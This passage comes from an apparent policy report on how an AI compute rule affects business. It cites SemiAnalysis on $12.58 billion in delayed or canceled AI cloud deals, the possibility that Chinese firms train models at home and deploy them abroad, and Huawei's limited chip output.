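The rule has already affected business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a SemiAnalysis article from early December, reports that the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and run the finished ones abroad. This would reverse the usual reason for going overseas, but it fits the 12-million limit because finished models can run on many small, separate clusters, while training a leading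 model takes a single large cluster.

Chinese companies would have trouble replacing the lost computing at home, because a million H100e is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.
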